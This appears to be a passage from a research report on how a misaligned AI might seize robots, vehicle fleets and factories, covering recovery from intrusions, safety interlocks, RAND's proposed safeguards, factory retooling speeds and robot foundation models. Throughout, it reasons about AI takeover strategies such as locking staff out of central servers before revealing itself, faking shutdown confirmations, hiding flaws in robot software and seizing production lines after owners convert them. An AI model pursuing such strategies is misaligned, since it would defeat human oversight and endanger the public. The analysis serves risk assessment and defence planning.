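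City officials had trouble reaching Waymo. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. The mayor couldn't get through at first either, but Waymo complied when he wrote to a co-chief executive demanding a halt. Its cars had stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and crews had to remove about 60 of them by hand. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, and removing them all by hand would be nearly 70 times as much work.

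Waymo acted faster in November 2026. California's motor vehicle department banned it from the state's freeways after its cars drove into a construction zone and one tried to pass the highway patrol. Kelety reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including cities outside California. The ban still came six days after the construction-zone incident. These cases also overstate the owner's chances, since Waymo had full control of its own systems in both. If a misaligned AI had been on its servers, Waymo might have ordered its cars to stop and received false confirmation that they had stopped.

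Stopping the machines is easier than making them safe to use again. Engineers would have to find out what the intruder had changed and reinstall the software, and the repeated intrusions in India show what can happen if they miss something. If an AI had written the original software, as in Shulman's scenario, even the company's backups might be unsafe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to clear. This is a forecast, and nobody has seen an AI do it.

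Recovery from conventional attacks can be fairly quick. Attackers took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days in 2026, according to Help Net Security. An AI that held a factory for only four days would gain very little from it, though the owner would lose money.

### Central control as an off switch

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at around the same time in Wuhan, China, some of them in the middle lanes of an elevated road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some passengers were too afraid to get out. The number of cars suggests that the fault lay in Baidu's central systems. If so, a single failure stopped them all.

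Central control lets an intruder reach every car, but also lets the owner stop them all. Whoever holds the central servers has the advantage, so an AI would try to lock the staff out before revealing itself. The owner could still ask for help from companies the AI might not control, such as the mobile network, the data centre hosting the servers or the electricity supplier. Machines without a central system are harder to seize all at once, but defenders would also have to stop them one at a time.

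Whether the owner or the AI has the advantage depends on what the AI wants from the machines. An owner who can halt a fleet of cars largely defeats an AI that needs them for transport, but may help one that wants to block roads. The blockage would be temporary, since tow trucks can eventually clear it.

### Factories and power stations

Factories, warehouses and power stations have known addresses and ordinary walls. Their staff know where the breakers are, and police can enter through the same doors as the workers. A welding arm bolted to the floor can injure someone who comes within reach, but it can't guard the gate. If a raid failed, soldiers could cut the power lines to the site or destroy it from a distance, and an AI without weapons to protect the site would have few ways to stop them.

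Governments might hesitate to retake a seized site by force, because workers could be trapped inside or the AI could threaten to release dangerous chemicals. Officials would also be reluctant to bomb expensive equipment that their own economy needed. If an AI seized thousands of sites at once, there would not be enough police to raid them all in a day. But each site's owner and employees could switch off the power, provided they understood what had happened and the AI had not persuaded them to keep working.

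An AI that hacked a missile base would have a similar problem. Soldiers around the missiles could disable them, and crews might refuse to help. The important difference is how long the AI would need to keep control. It might fire a missile before anyone regained control, whereas a car factory might need months to produce anything that helps the AI survive. Weak defences would make the factory easier for the AI to seize, but also easier for the police to retake.

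RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that governments lack a common framework for analysing and responding to these incidents. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reports in *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* that US agencies have not yet adapted their programmes for catching untrustworthy employees to cover AI models that do the same work.

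Some governments have restricted equipment from foreign suppliers. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule that bars sales of connected passenger cars with certain Chinese- or Russian-linked software from model year 2027, and with certain hardware from model year 2030. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 to prevent Chinese companies from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery plants, whose inverters (devices that convert their current for the grid) often accept commands over the internet. These measures reduce the number of foreign companies that can send a machine an update, but they would do little about a misaligned AI inside a domestic supplier.

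### RAND's safeguards and their costs

Vermeer and colleagues suggest building protection into robots before they become common. Robotics is still a young industry, so they think changing designs would be fairly cheap now and much harder once companies and customers had settled into habits.

One proposal from Vermeer and colleagues is to let robots receive software updates only when they are at rest and physically wired to an authorised charging station. This would stop anyone from changing a moving robot's software over the air. They also argue that it would get urgent fixes installed more reliably, because robots have to return to charge. But the station would presumably get its updates from the manufacturer, so an AI that controlled the manufacturer's servers could still send malicious software to every robot, which would install it at its next charge. The rule would slow the attack and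 give people time to notice, but the manufacturer would also need independent checks on the software.

Robots would accept wireless communication only from authorised sources, including human controllers, who could steer a robot away from danger over an encrypted channel. Robots would also carry receivers for two kinds of signal, one warning them away from places such as oil storage sites and the other ordering a safe shutdown. During a shutdown, the robot would avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, then go to a safe area to wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would have to crash where it would do the least harm.

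A shutdown receiver would be most useful if it worked independently of the software an intruder might have changed. But anyone who took over the transmitters could halt useful robots, including those repairing damage from an attack. The proposals come with a general warning that any real version would need careful thought about such trade-offs.

Vermeer and colleagues also borrow a principle from cybersecurity called least functionality, which means giving a system only the features it needs. A robot that doesn't have to handle objects would have no hands, and its motors would be no faster or stronger than its job required. Manufacturers would have to justify any extra ability. For the same reason, Vermeer and colleagues favour specialised robots over general ones.

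Their strictest proposals would ban artificial general intelligence from the systems that control mobile robots, cars and drones, which would instead use narrower AI that can only navigate and do its assigned task. General AI could still help create that narrower software, but it could not build or install a robot's controller without direct human authorisation and supervision. This would address Shulman's worry that AI systems might deliberately write flawed robot software, but only if the human supervisors could find the flaws. They might well miss them in software that a more capable AI had designed to look harmless.

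These measures have considerable drawbacks. Vermeer and colleagues write that there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" options, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable to its owner. They think broad bans are neither desirable nor feasible outside the most sensitive settings. For example, they would usually allow robot vacuums in homes and offices, with more rules near vulnerable people, but ban them completely in military command centres and the Oval Office. They would also ban all civilian use of weaponised general-purpose robots that run on artificial general intelligence.

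A ban would be hard to enforce even if people agreed on it. Malicious builders would ignore it, legitimate companies might follow its wording while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues also worry that restrictions could weaken US manufacturers against Chinese competitors, which would leave Americans with more robots from a country that could use them for spying or sabotage.

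Some of the proposals could also conflict. Least functionality would limit a robot's onboard computing, but a robot with a small computer might need a constant connection to a distant server to do complicated work. The wireless rules are meant to restrict such connections. A specialised robot with a simple job could avoid the conflict, but a general-purpose humanoid probably couldn't.

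## What safety interlocks and emergency stops prevent

RAND's proposed safeguards would mostly apply to future robots, but factories have used automatic safeguards for decades. A safety interlock is a device, often wired separately from the main controller, that stops a machine when a safety condition fails, such as when someone opens a gate. Engineers install interlocks to protect workers from accidents, and interlocks would also limit what a misaligned AI could do with a machine, although much less for some machines than for others.

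### The robot cell

A factory arm can move fast and reach far beyond its base, so factories usually keep people out of the fenced area where it works, called a robot cell. The US workplace safety agency OSHA describes the usual equipment in its Technical Manual. Opening the gate in the fence stops the robot. Where the fence needs an opening, a row of light beams called a light curtain can stop the robot when a hand or body breaks a beam. Pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners detect people on the floor.

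Technicians sometimes have to stand inside the fence while the robot has power, for example to teach it new movements. They put the robot into manual mode, which limits it to 250 millimetres a second, and steer it with a hand-held controller. The controller has a three-position enabling switch, and the robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, since a frightened person might do either. OSHA describes a principle called single point of control, which means that nobody can start or override the robot from elsewhere while one source controls it. If the robot enforces this properly, a remote operator cannot move it while a technician is working beside it.

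Before repairing a machine, workers disconnect the power and put a lock and a warning label on the switch. OSHA describes an accident in which someone accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. A lock would have prevented this, and it would also stop anyone from starting the robot over a network.

Emergency stop buttons let anyone nearby halt a machine. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, from the motor control supplier Motor Control Warehouse, describes them as a backup to other protections. The buttons work only if someone notices the danger and can reach one.

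### How machines stop, and how reliably

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and moving parts may coast before they come to rest. A category 1 stop brakes the robot under control and then cuts power. A category 2 stop brakes it under control but leaves the power on, so it can restart quickly. According to Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013), stop commands must take priority over start commands, and category 0 and 1 stops must work in every operating mode.

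Another standard, ISO 13849, grades how dependable each safety function is. A safety function is a single protective job, such as stopping the robot when the gate opens. The grades, called performance levels, depend on how often a dangerous failure would occur on average. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines this as a failure that prevents the safety function from working when needed, or makes it less likely to work. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range for each level as a rate per hour, which converts to these times for a machine that runs without a break:

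| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 in 333,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 333,000 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The main safety standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, uses these levels. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the 2025 revision suggests a level for each safety function, whereas the old edition required level d for safety functions in general. The stop triggered by a gate or light curtain should reach level d, as should the enabling switch and the manual speed limit. The emergency stop needs only level c. Designers can choose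 a different level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. The revision also adds a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only level b.

The EU gave the revised standard legal weight in September 2026, so regulators there will presume that manufacturers who follow it meet the safety requirements it covers. But factories had installed most of the 5 million robots in use in 2025 before the revision came out.

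Performance levels measure accidental failures, so they are a poor guide to deliberate sabotage. A gate switch that would fail by chance once in 500 years could fail at any time if somebody tampered with it. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists cybersecurity among the additions to the revised standard, but only as far as it affects robot safety. Hackers have already attacked industrial safety systems.

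### Physical limits and software limits

Physical limits are the hardest to change remotely. An arm bolted to the floor cannot leave its mounting or stretch beyond its length, whatever its program contains. Engineers can also fit a mechanical stop, a solid block that keeps a joint from turning too far.

Hardwired protections are the next most dependable. In the simplest version, opening the gate breaks an electrical circuit that the motors need to run, so changing the robot's program wouldn't keep the arm moving. An ABB manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop* shows a common variation, in which sensors connect to dedicated safety inputs on the robot's controller and a signal there triggers a category 0 or 1 stop.

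Machines increasingly use safety-rated controllers, which are computers that run specially tested software to enforce limits on speed, force and position. These let an engineer change the area in which a robot arm may move without rebuilding the cell. But the limits are settings, and someone with enough access could change them. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the safety settings, to see whether the settings have changed since the last inspection. This would catch tampering only if staff made the comparison and could trust the result.

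The difference between physical and software limits matters a lot for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence. OSHA explains that some are safe because they are too weak or slow to cause injury. Others are stronger and rely on sensors and safety functions to limit their force, so they usually run well below their maximum speed and load. An intruder would gain much more by changing the stronger robots' settings.

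### What interlocks mean for a seized factory

An AI that controlled a robot arm's program could change the arm's path, but the arm would still be confined to its cell. Any employee could stop it by opening the interlocked gate, even without knowing about the takeover. The owner could also shut the site down remotely.

Restarting a machine is often harder than stopping it. US machine safety rules require a reset after a category 0 stop, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. In a fenced cell, a person often has to check that nobody is inside and press a button nearby. But some robots can restart by themselves, and OSHA allows this for collaborative robots when sensors confirm that no workers remain in the area.

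Resets could be a serious problem for an AI without workers. Suppose a factory has 200 cells, and each stops once a day and needs five minutes of someone's time. Resetting them would take about 17 hours of work a day, which three people could handle. But if the cells formed a single line with no parts stored between them, a stoppage would occur about every seven minutes, and without anyone to reset the cells, the line would not run for long. This illustrates, on a small scale, Lee's argument that production can depend on a few minor human tasks.

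Interlocks don't control the quality of the work. With its gate shut and its speed within the limits, a robot arm could still leave weak welds, drill holes in the wrong place, ruin parts or damage its own tools. The safety circuit would not stop it, because nobody would be in danger at the time. Customers might be in danger later if faulty brakes or batteries left the factory.

Interlocks also would not prevent an AI from using a robot cell for its normal purpose. An AI could take delivery of vans from a van factory while every safety function worked perfectly. Making a different product would usually require people to enter the cells and change the tools and fixtures. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance, when workers may be within reach of the robot's arm. Workers who knew that a hostile AI controlled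 the arms might refuse to enter unless they could lock off the power, so working interlocks could make it easier for the AI to get their help.

### Cars, drones and warehouse robots

The factory standard does not cover aircraft, military machines or service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). These machines cannot rely on a fence, so their safety depends more on onboard software.

A driverless car's main equivalent of an emergency stop is to slow down and pull over, or to stop in its lane if it can't pull over. Aurora's trucks do this when a request for remote help goes unanswered. Waymo has described a second computer in its cars that can stop the car if the main one fails. This protects well against a broken computer, but much less well against someone who can change the software on both. Waymo also limits its cars to areas it has mapped and approved, but software enforces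 that boundary too, and nothing physically keeps a car inside it except the range of its battery or fuel tank.

A factory interlock can nearly always treat stopping as safe, but stopping on a road can create danger, as it did when Baidu cars halted in the middle lanes in Wuhan.

Delivery drones face the same problem, since a drone that cut its motors in the air would fall. When a drone loses its radio link, it typically flies back to base or lands at a place chosen in advance. UPS's drones also have a geofence and a parachute. Returning to base and staying inside a geofence both depend on software and accurate positioning. In January 2025 the drone maker DJI changed its US system so that pilots received warnings in many places where the software had previously blocked flight. Software updates cannot remove the limits set by a drone's small battery and light payload.

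Most warehouse robots have wheels and stay upright without power, so an ordinary stop works well. According to OSHA, they also use sensors to detect obstacles and avoid collisions. As of June 2026, ISO's separate safety standard for industrial mobile robots was a working draft, although driverless industrial trucks already had their own standard.

### Robots that fall over without power

A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, so losing power creates a new hazard, explains Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, works well for a bolted-down arm but could drop a humanoid onto the person the stop was meant to protect. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, calls stability the critical bottleneck in writing standards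 for these robots.

Agility Robotics wanted to move beyond robots that simply shut off and need restarting, its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. When its sensors detect a person, Digit 5 can move around them, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close. Agility plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027, so the robot has no record in ordinary use yet.

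A humanoid robot needs working sensors, motors and software to sit down safely. If an intruder controlled the software, the owner might have to cut the power and let the robot fall, which would stop it but endanger anyone beside it.

Standards for walking robots were unfinished in late 2026. BSI explains that existing rules left a gap because the factory-robot standard does not address the risks of moving around, the driverless-truck standard excludes machines that balance, and the service-robot standard does not cover industry. ISO approved work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. By June 2026 it was consulting its committee on a draft, which was still under review in September and had yet to go to a vote among 89 member countries. Franklin said the aim was to publish the standard around May 2028. The standard will cover the robots themselves in workplaces closed to the public,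 and ISO plans a second part on how companies install and use them.

Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia "100 standard" da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) reports that China's draft guidelines, published in August, set a target of a national system of humanoid standards by 2028. In December the industry ministry announced plans for nine mandatory standards, including electrical and mechanical safety, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). The ministry allowed 18 months to write the standard on ethical design, which will require a button that turns off the robot's emotional mode.

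### How much of a barrier interlocks are

| Machine | Limits that do not depend on software | Limits that depend on software | Strength as a barrier to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | Mounting, reach, fence, hardwired stops | Speed limits, working zones | Strong against attacks on people; weak against bad work or normal production |
| Collaborative arm | Mounting, reach, weak motors on some models | Force and speed limits on stronger models | Moderate; depends on the model and its tool |
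| Warehouse robot | Walls, limited movements | Obstacle detection, permitted routes | Moderate against collisions; weak against blocking the building |
| Robotaxi or truck | Battery or fuel | Safe stopping, service area | Weak |
| Delivery drone | Battery, small payload | Geofence, return to base | Weak, though its size limits the harm |
| Humanoid | Battery; cutting the power makes it fall | Detecting people, balancing, sitting down | Weak to moderate |

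These ratings are judgements about typical machines, and a badly maintained cell could be worse than a well-designed humanoid. They also assume that an intruder controls the ordinary software but hasn't physically altered the machine. An AI with human helpers on site could have them alter the machine.

If the control room sends harmful commands, a power grid's protective relays may still disconnect lines in time to prevent damage to equipment. But disconnecting enough lines causes a blackout, so the relays protect the equipment better than they protect the people who need electricity.

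For humanoids, much depends on whether manufacturers build in independent safety systems before the standards are ready. If production kept doubling every six months, the rate Denain and Rivière found, manufacturers would make more than 300,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027. ISO does not expect to publish its standard until May 2028, and it would not automatically change robots that customers had already bought.

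## How quickly factories can switch to new products

A seized van factory could keep making vans even with every interlock working. But to maintain itself, a misaligned AI would also need robots, spare parts and electrical equipment, and most factories make none of these. The AI would have to retool some factories, which means changing their fixtures, tools, programs and suppliers to make a different product. How long that takes depends mainly on how different the new product is.

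### Three kinds of change

A factory can switch between similar products in minutes if it already has the tools for both. A press that stamps car doors can stamp bonnets once workers swap the dies, the heavy shaped tools that form the metal. In the late 1960s, a swap on one large press at Toyota took about four hours. Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who advised the company, reported cutting this to three minutes, largely by having workers prepare the next die while the press was still running.

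Switching an existing line to a new model takes weeks or months. In 2014 Ford planned 13 weeks of downtime, spread over two plants, to switch its F-150 pickup from a steel body to an aluminium one. Retooling a whole assembly plant takes longer. Denain and Rivière estimate 6 to 10 months for US carmakers, and 8 to 10 months for Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to go from petrol cars to electric ones. Engineers usually do much of the design work and order many of the tools before the line stops, so the full change takes longer than the shutdown.

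Switching times vary most when the new product is completely different. Carmakers have taken about a month to start making a simple medical device, but three years to bring a bomber plant up to its planned rate. Sometimes building a new factory is as quick as converting an old one. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a new factory in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, so converting an old one saves much more time there.

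### What a different product requires

Suppose an AI controlled a car plant and wanted to make humanoid robots there. It would first need a design detailed enough to manufacture from, including the material and tolerance (the permitted error in size) of every part. The AI could greatly speed up the design work, or steal a robot maker's drawings.

The plant would then need new fixtures, the frames and clamps that hold parts in position, and new tools for the robots' wrists. A fixture for a car door can't hold a robot's thigh. AI could design a replacement in minutes, but somebody has to cut it from metal on a machine tool and fit it to the line. This equipment can be the most expensive part of the job. When the US government expanded aircraft production in 1940, the tools, fixtures, materials and other equipment cost more than the new buildings, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*,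 a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

AI could probably shorten robot programming more than any other step. It could write programs for hundreds of arms at once and test them in a digital twin, a detailed computer simulation of the factory. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026) cautions that such simulations used to break when the lighting or the shape of an object changed, though newer AI models may help.

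Outside suppliers would have to go through the same steps for their own parts. An AI could send them drawings and orders immediately, but they would still need new tools, raw materials and a reason to accept the work. If one supplier of an essential part refused or fell behind, the line could not finish any robots.

The next step is commissioning, when workers install the equipment, make trial parts, measure them and correct what is wrong. Faults that don't show up in the drawings tend to appear at this stage. AI could diagnose these faults faster, but people would still move the clamps and replace worn or badly cut pieces.

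Production then ramps up slowly as workers gain experience and managers remove bottlenecks. This learning can go on for years. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, reports that the labour needed to build each B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later.

AI would therefore save the most time on design, programming and diagnosis, and the least on fixtures, suppliers' tools and installation. If thinking and waiting for decisions took up half of a ten-month conversion, and AI eliminated that half, the conversion would still take five months. The real share is unknown and probably varies a lot between products.

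### Car makers and wartime aircraft

During the Second World War, the United States switched much of its car industry to making aircraft, and some people expected this to be quick. In December 1940 Philip Murray, who led a large federation of unions, announced a plan to use the industry's idle capacity. According to *Serious Study*, a newspaper report of the time, he claimed that after six months of preparation the industry could make 500 fighters a day, or about 150,000 a year. Walter Reuther, the union organiser behind the plan, told radio listeners that the car industry used only half of its capacity over a year and could adapt the rest to make planes (*Speeches; Aircraft Production*, 1940).

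A critic's article in the archive file *Debate; Reuther Plan* called the figure ridiculous, because Detroit lacked some of the machine tools and skills that aircraft needed. The government never carried out the plan as Reuther proposed it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, a year after he proposed it, none of the new combat-plane factories that the government had authorised since June 1940 had finished a plane. At its peak in 1944, the entire US industry made about 96,000 military aircraft of all types.

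The best-known case is Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made B-24 bombers. The factory was new, so Ford was converting its methods and managers more than its buildings. Baime, writing for History.com, says construction began in spring 1941, when aviation experts insisted that Ford could not mass-produce such a plane. The first bomber came out in September 1942. Ford did not reach its target of one an hour until April 1944, when workers built 453 planes in 468 working hours, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the site by The Henry Ford museum. That was three years after construction began and 19 months after the first plane.

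Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24, and each change meant expensive alterations to the line at Ford's Willow Run plant. Ford started production later than most aircraft makers and needed more help from them than it had expected. The plant eventually succeeded, making 8,685 bombers by June 1945, including 1,893 shipped as kits for other plants to assemble.

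People did nearly all of this work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 1944) counted about 59,000 workers at the main airframe makers in January 1940 and 936,000 in November 1943. Willow Run trained new employees in its own classrooms, and more than 15,000 of them were women. The government supplied 89% of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

Companies did not always cooperate, even though they were on the same side. Henry Ford refused to make Rolls-Royce engines because some would go to Britain, so the government turned to Packard. Hamilton Standard, which dominated the market for hydraulic propellers, told the Air Corps that it did not want other firms making them. Many small firms preferred civilian work until the war cut it back. Officials often had to press established suppliers hard to let new ones in.

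The plants' later problems offer some support for people who expect AI to speed up the switch to new products. In December 1942 four of the new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. The official history blames poor management and shortages of materials and labour, among other difficulties. One study it cites found that the time companies needed to build up their management was one of the main limits on the expansion. AI could supply managers much faster than the aircraft companies could train them, but it could not supply the missing materials or factory workers.

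### Ventilators, tank parts and humanoids

Carmakers moved much faster in 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March, General Motors announced a partnership with Ventec, a small ventilator company. GM workers began shipping ventilators from an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, about a month later and finished an order for 30,000 at the start of September. Ford and GE Healthcare made 50,000 of a simpler model, which runs on air pressure without electricity, at a Ford parts plant in Michigan. They finished around the end of August, having aimed for early July.

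Both projects used existing designs, and workers could assemble the machines by hand at benches. Suppliers were willing to help in an emergency, and GM's purchasing staff found sources for hundreds of parts within weeks. The government had promised to buy the ventilators and had invoked emergency powers over GM. An AI that persuaded people it was responding to a similar emergency might get the same help, at least for a simple product.

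Small attack drones also do not need a conventional factory. Denain and Rivière note that drone production for the war in Ukraine began in small workshops. Production of heavier military equipment takes longer to set up. In February 2025 the tank maker KNDS agreed to take over a railway-carriage plant in Görlitz, Germany, to make parts for armoured vehicles. It planned to take over the plant in stages over about two years and keep about half of the roughly 700 employees, who already knew how to work with large metal structures.

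The closest test of converting a car line to robots is at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. In January 2026 Tesla announced that it would stop making its Model S and Model X cars there and use the space for Optimus, its humanoid robot. The last cars came off the line in May. Dnistran reports in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots* that Tesla then stripped out the line in 46 days.

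Clearing out the old line was the easy part. Workers broke up the concrete channels in the floor and removed the conveyors and robot arms, so the new line reused little besides the space. An AI that seized a car plant for its robots might have to remove them before it could make the product it wanted.

In July, Tesla planned to start producing its Optimus robot at the end of that month or in August. *Tesla zlikwidowała linię Modelu S i X* (2026), a Polish news report, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warned that output would be extremely slow at first because everything was new. An Optimus has about 10,000 different parts, and Tesla had to build their supply chain from scratch.

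Musk wants Fremont to make a million Optimus robots a year but has set no firm date. 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian site, reported that Tesla hoped to reach a rate of tens or hundreds of thousands a year by the end of 2026. Tesla has told investors that Optimus will be its biggest product, so these targets may be optimistic. But its actual progress is a reasonable guide to how fast a well-funded carmaker can convert a factory without superhuman AI, because Tesla owned the building, wanted the conversion and already had a pilot line for Optimus.

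### Estimates for converted car factories

Some forecasters expect very capable AI to convert the car industry on a much larger scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author on *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that a rich company with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would probably buy car factories or partner with their owners. The company would convert the factories to make many kinds of robots, and machine tools for more factories. At first it would pay millions of people to do the work under AI direction.

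Shulman told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) that the car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, and that it could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it produced the same mass of robots instead. He thought AI-directed workers, existing robot makers and converted car plants could produce enough robots in less than a year to do more physical work than all of humanity. He accepted that wartime conversion took several years, but pointed out that it happened without superhuman managers.

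Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, shows the arithmetic behind a similar figure. He takes 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each and robots of 80 kilograms, and assumes that factories lose half of their capacity in the switch:

90 million × 1,500 ÷ 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion and guesses that reaching that number might take less than five years. He describes his figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and asks readers who know about manufacturing whether such a conversion is feasible.

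Mass is a doubtful basis for the estimate, because a robot packs many motors, gears and sensors into a small weight. Denain and Rivière estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot of floor space each year, and that a humanoid factory would make about 0.09 robots. At those rates, the plants that make 90 million cars would make only about 80 million humanoids, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. The humanoid rate is also uncertain, because Denain and Rivière got it by taking 40% off a production target that one robot maker has not yet met.

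Suppliers are a bigger obstacle. Making a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times the world's current output of planetary reducers, the gears in some of a humanoid's main joints. One reader of Todd's post objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because a large car plant relies on several layers of suppliers that can fill a whole region. The reader guessed that robots would take 20 years to go from the lab to mass production, but gave no calculation.

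One commenter on Todd's post guessed that even without advanced AI, a wartime effort could increase humanoid robot production tenfold every year, taking it from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. With superintelligence, the commenter guessed, reaching a billion might take about one year. Todd replied that five years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot, and that wartime industry had not quite managed it.

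The historical record supports Todd's doubt. The table uses growth rates that Denain and Rivière collected for products that suddenly became urgent. The last column shows how long humanoid production would take to grow from 10,000 to a billion a year at each rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after | Years from 10,000 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | almost none | 4.65 times | 7 |
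| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 8 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 11 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 18 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | almost none | 1.7 times | 22 |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 41 |

None of these products came close to growing tenfold a year, even with governments paying and most suppliers cooperating. US military aircraft output grew about 16-fold from 1940 to 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Aircraft also became heavier, so the total weight produced grew faster, about 2.6-fold a year.

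Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. At 10 times the speed, factories could in theory be making a billion robots a year within a year or two. But the first factory conversions would take up much of that time unless AI shortened them drastically, and the robots would need parts from suppliers that had finished their own conversions.

All of these forecasts, like the growth estimates from Binder and from Davidson and Hadshar, assume willing owners. A hostile AI would probably do better to let owners like Tesla convert their production lines for their own reasons and seize the lines afterwards.

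### General Motors and the factory without people

In the 1980s General Motors spent heavily on robots that could not cope with ordinary variation in the work. Its chairman, Roger Smith, wanted a "lights-out" factory, one with machines and no people, to compete with Japanese rivals. The Economist describes the result, in Saginaw, Michigan, as a shambles. The robots could not tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly. Costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually closed the plant. Other accounts place the trouble with bumpers and paint at GM's assembly plant in Detroit-Hamtramck, since Saginaw made axles.

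GM owned the factories, employed the engineers and could call in the robots' manufacturers. An AI that took over a plant and sent the staff home would not have that help. It would probably have much better software than GM did, but its robots would still run into unplanned problems such as misaligned parts, jammed feeders and worn tools.

Modern plants are much more flexible. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, took robots that had fitted the home button on older models and reprogrammed them to install microchips. Siemens makes 1,500 variants of machine controllers at its factory in Amberg, Germany. The plant produces about 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with roughly the same number of workers. Rockwell Automation, a US company, is piloting a more autonomous factory, but only at a small site in Singapore.

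An AI that seized the Amberg plant could probably switch quickly between those 1,500 variants, and the controllers it made would be useful for building other machines. Making electric motors or robot hands there would require new suppliers. It would also require new fixtures, unless the robots could learn unfamiliar tasks well enough to work without purpose-built equipment.

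## How far general-purpose robots can be given new tasks

Some robots can now attempt jobs that nobody programmed them to do. They run on robot foundation models, which are large models trained on images, language and robot movements to control robots across many tasks. Engineers can spend months programming and testing factory arms for a new job. If foundation models became reliable, an instruction or a few hours of extra training might be enough. Retasking, which means giving a machine a different job without changing its hardware, would then be much easier for the machine's owner and for a misaligned AI that had seized it.

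### How the models work

Engineers build almost all of these models the same way, according to *HarnessPAI* (2026), a paper on improving robot control. They start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to relate pictures to words, and attach a smaller network, called an action head, which turns the larger model's interpretation of a scene into movements. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, follows this pattern, as do the models of the US startup Physical Intelligence.

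*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model of the same name, which the startup released in April 2026. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, usually one facing forward and one on each wrist, along with up to six earlier frames taken a second apart. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt. For peeling vegetables, the prompt names the task and the next step, picking up the peeler. A separate model can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. This picture can show where the gripper should hold an object, which a short instruction usually leaves out.

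The action head starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 small movements, which take about one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then plans again from new pictures. The robot can therefore respond within about half a second if an object slips or someone moves it.

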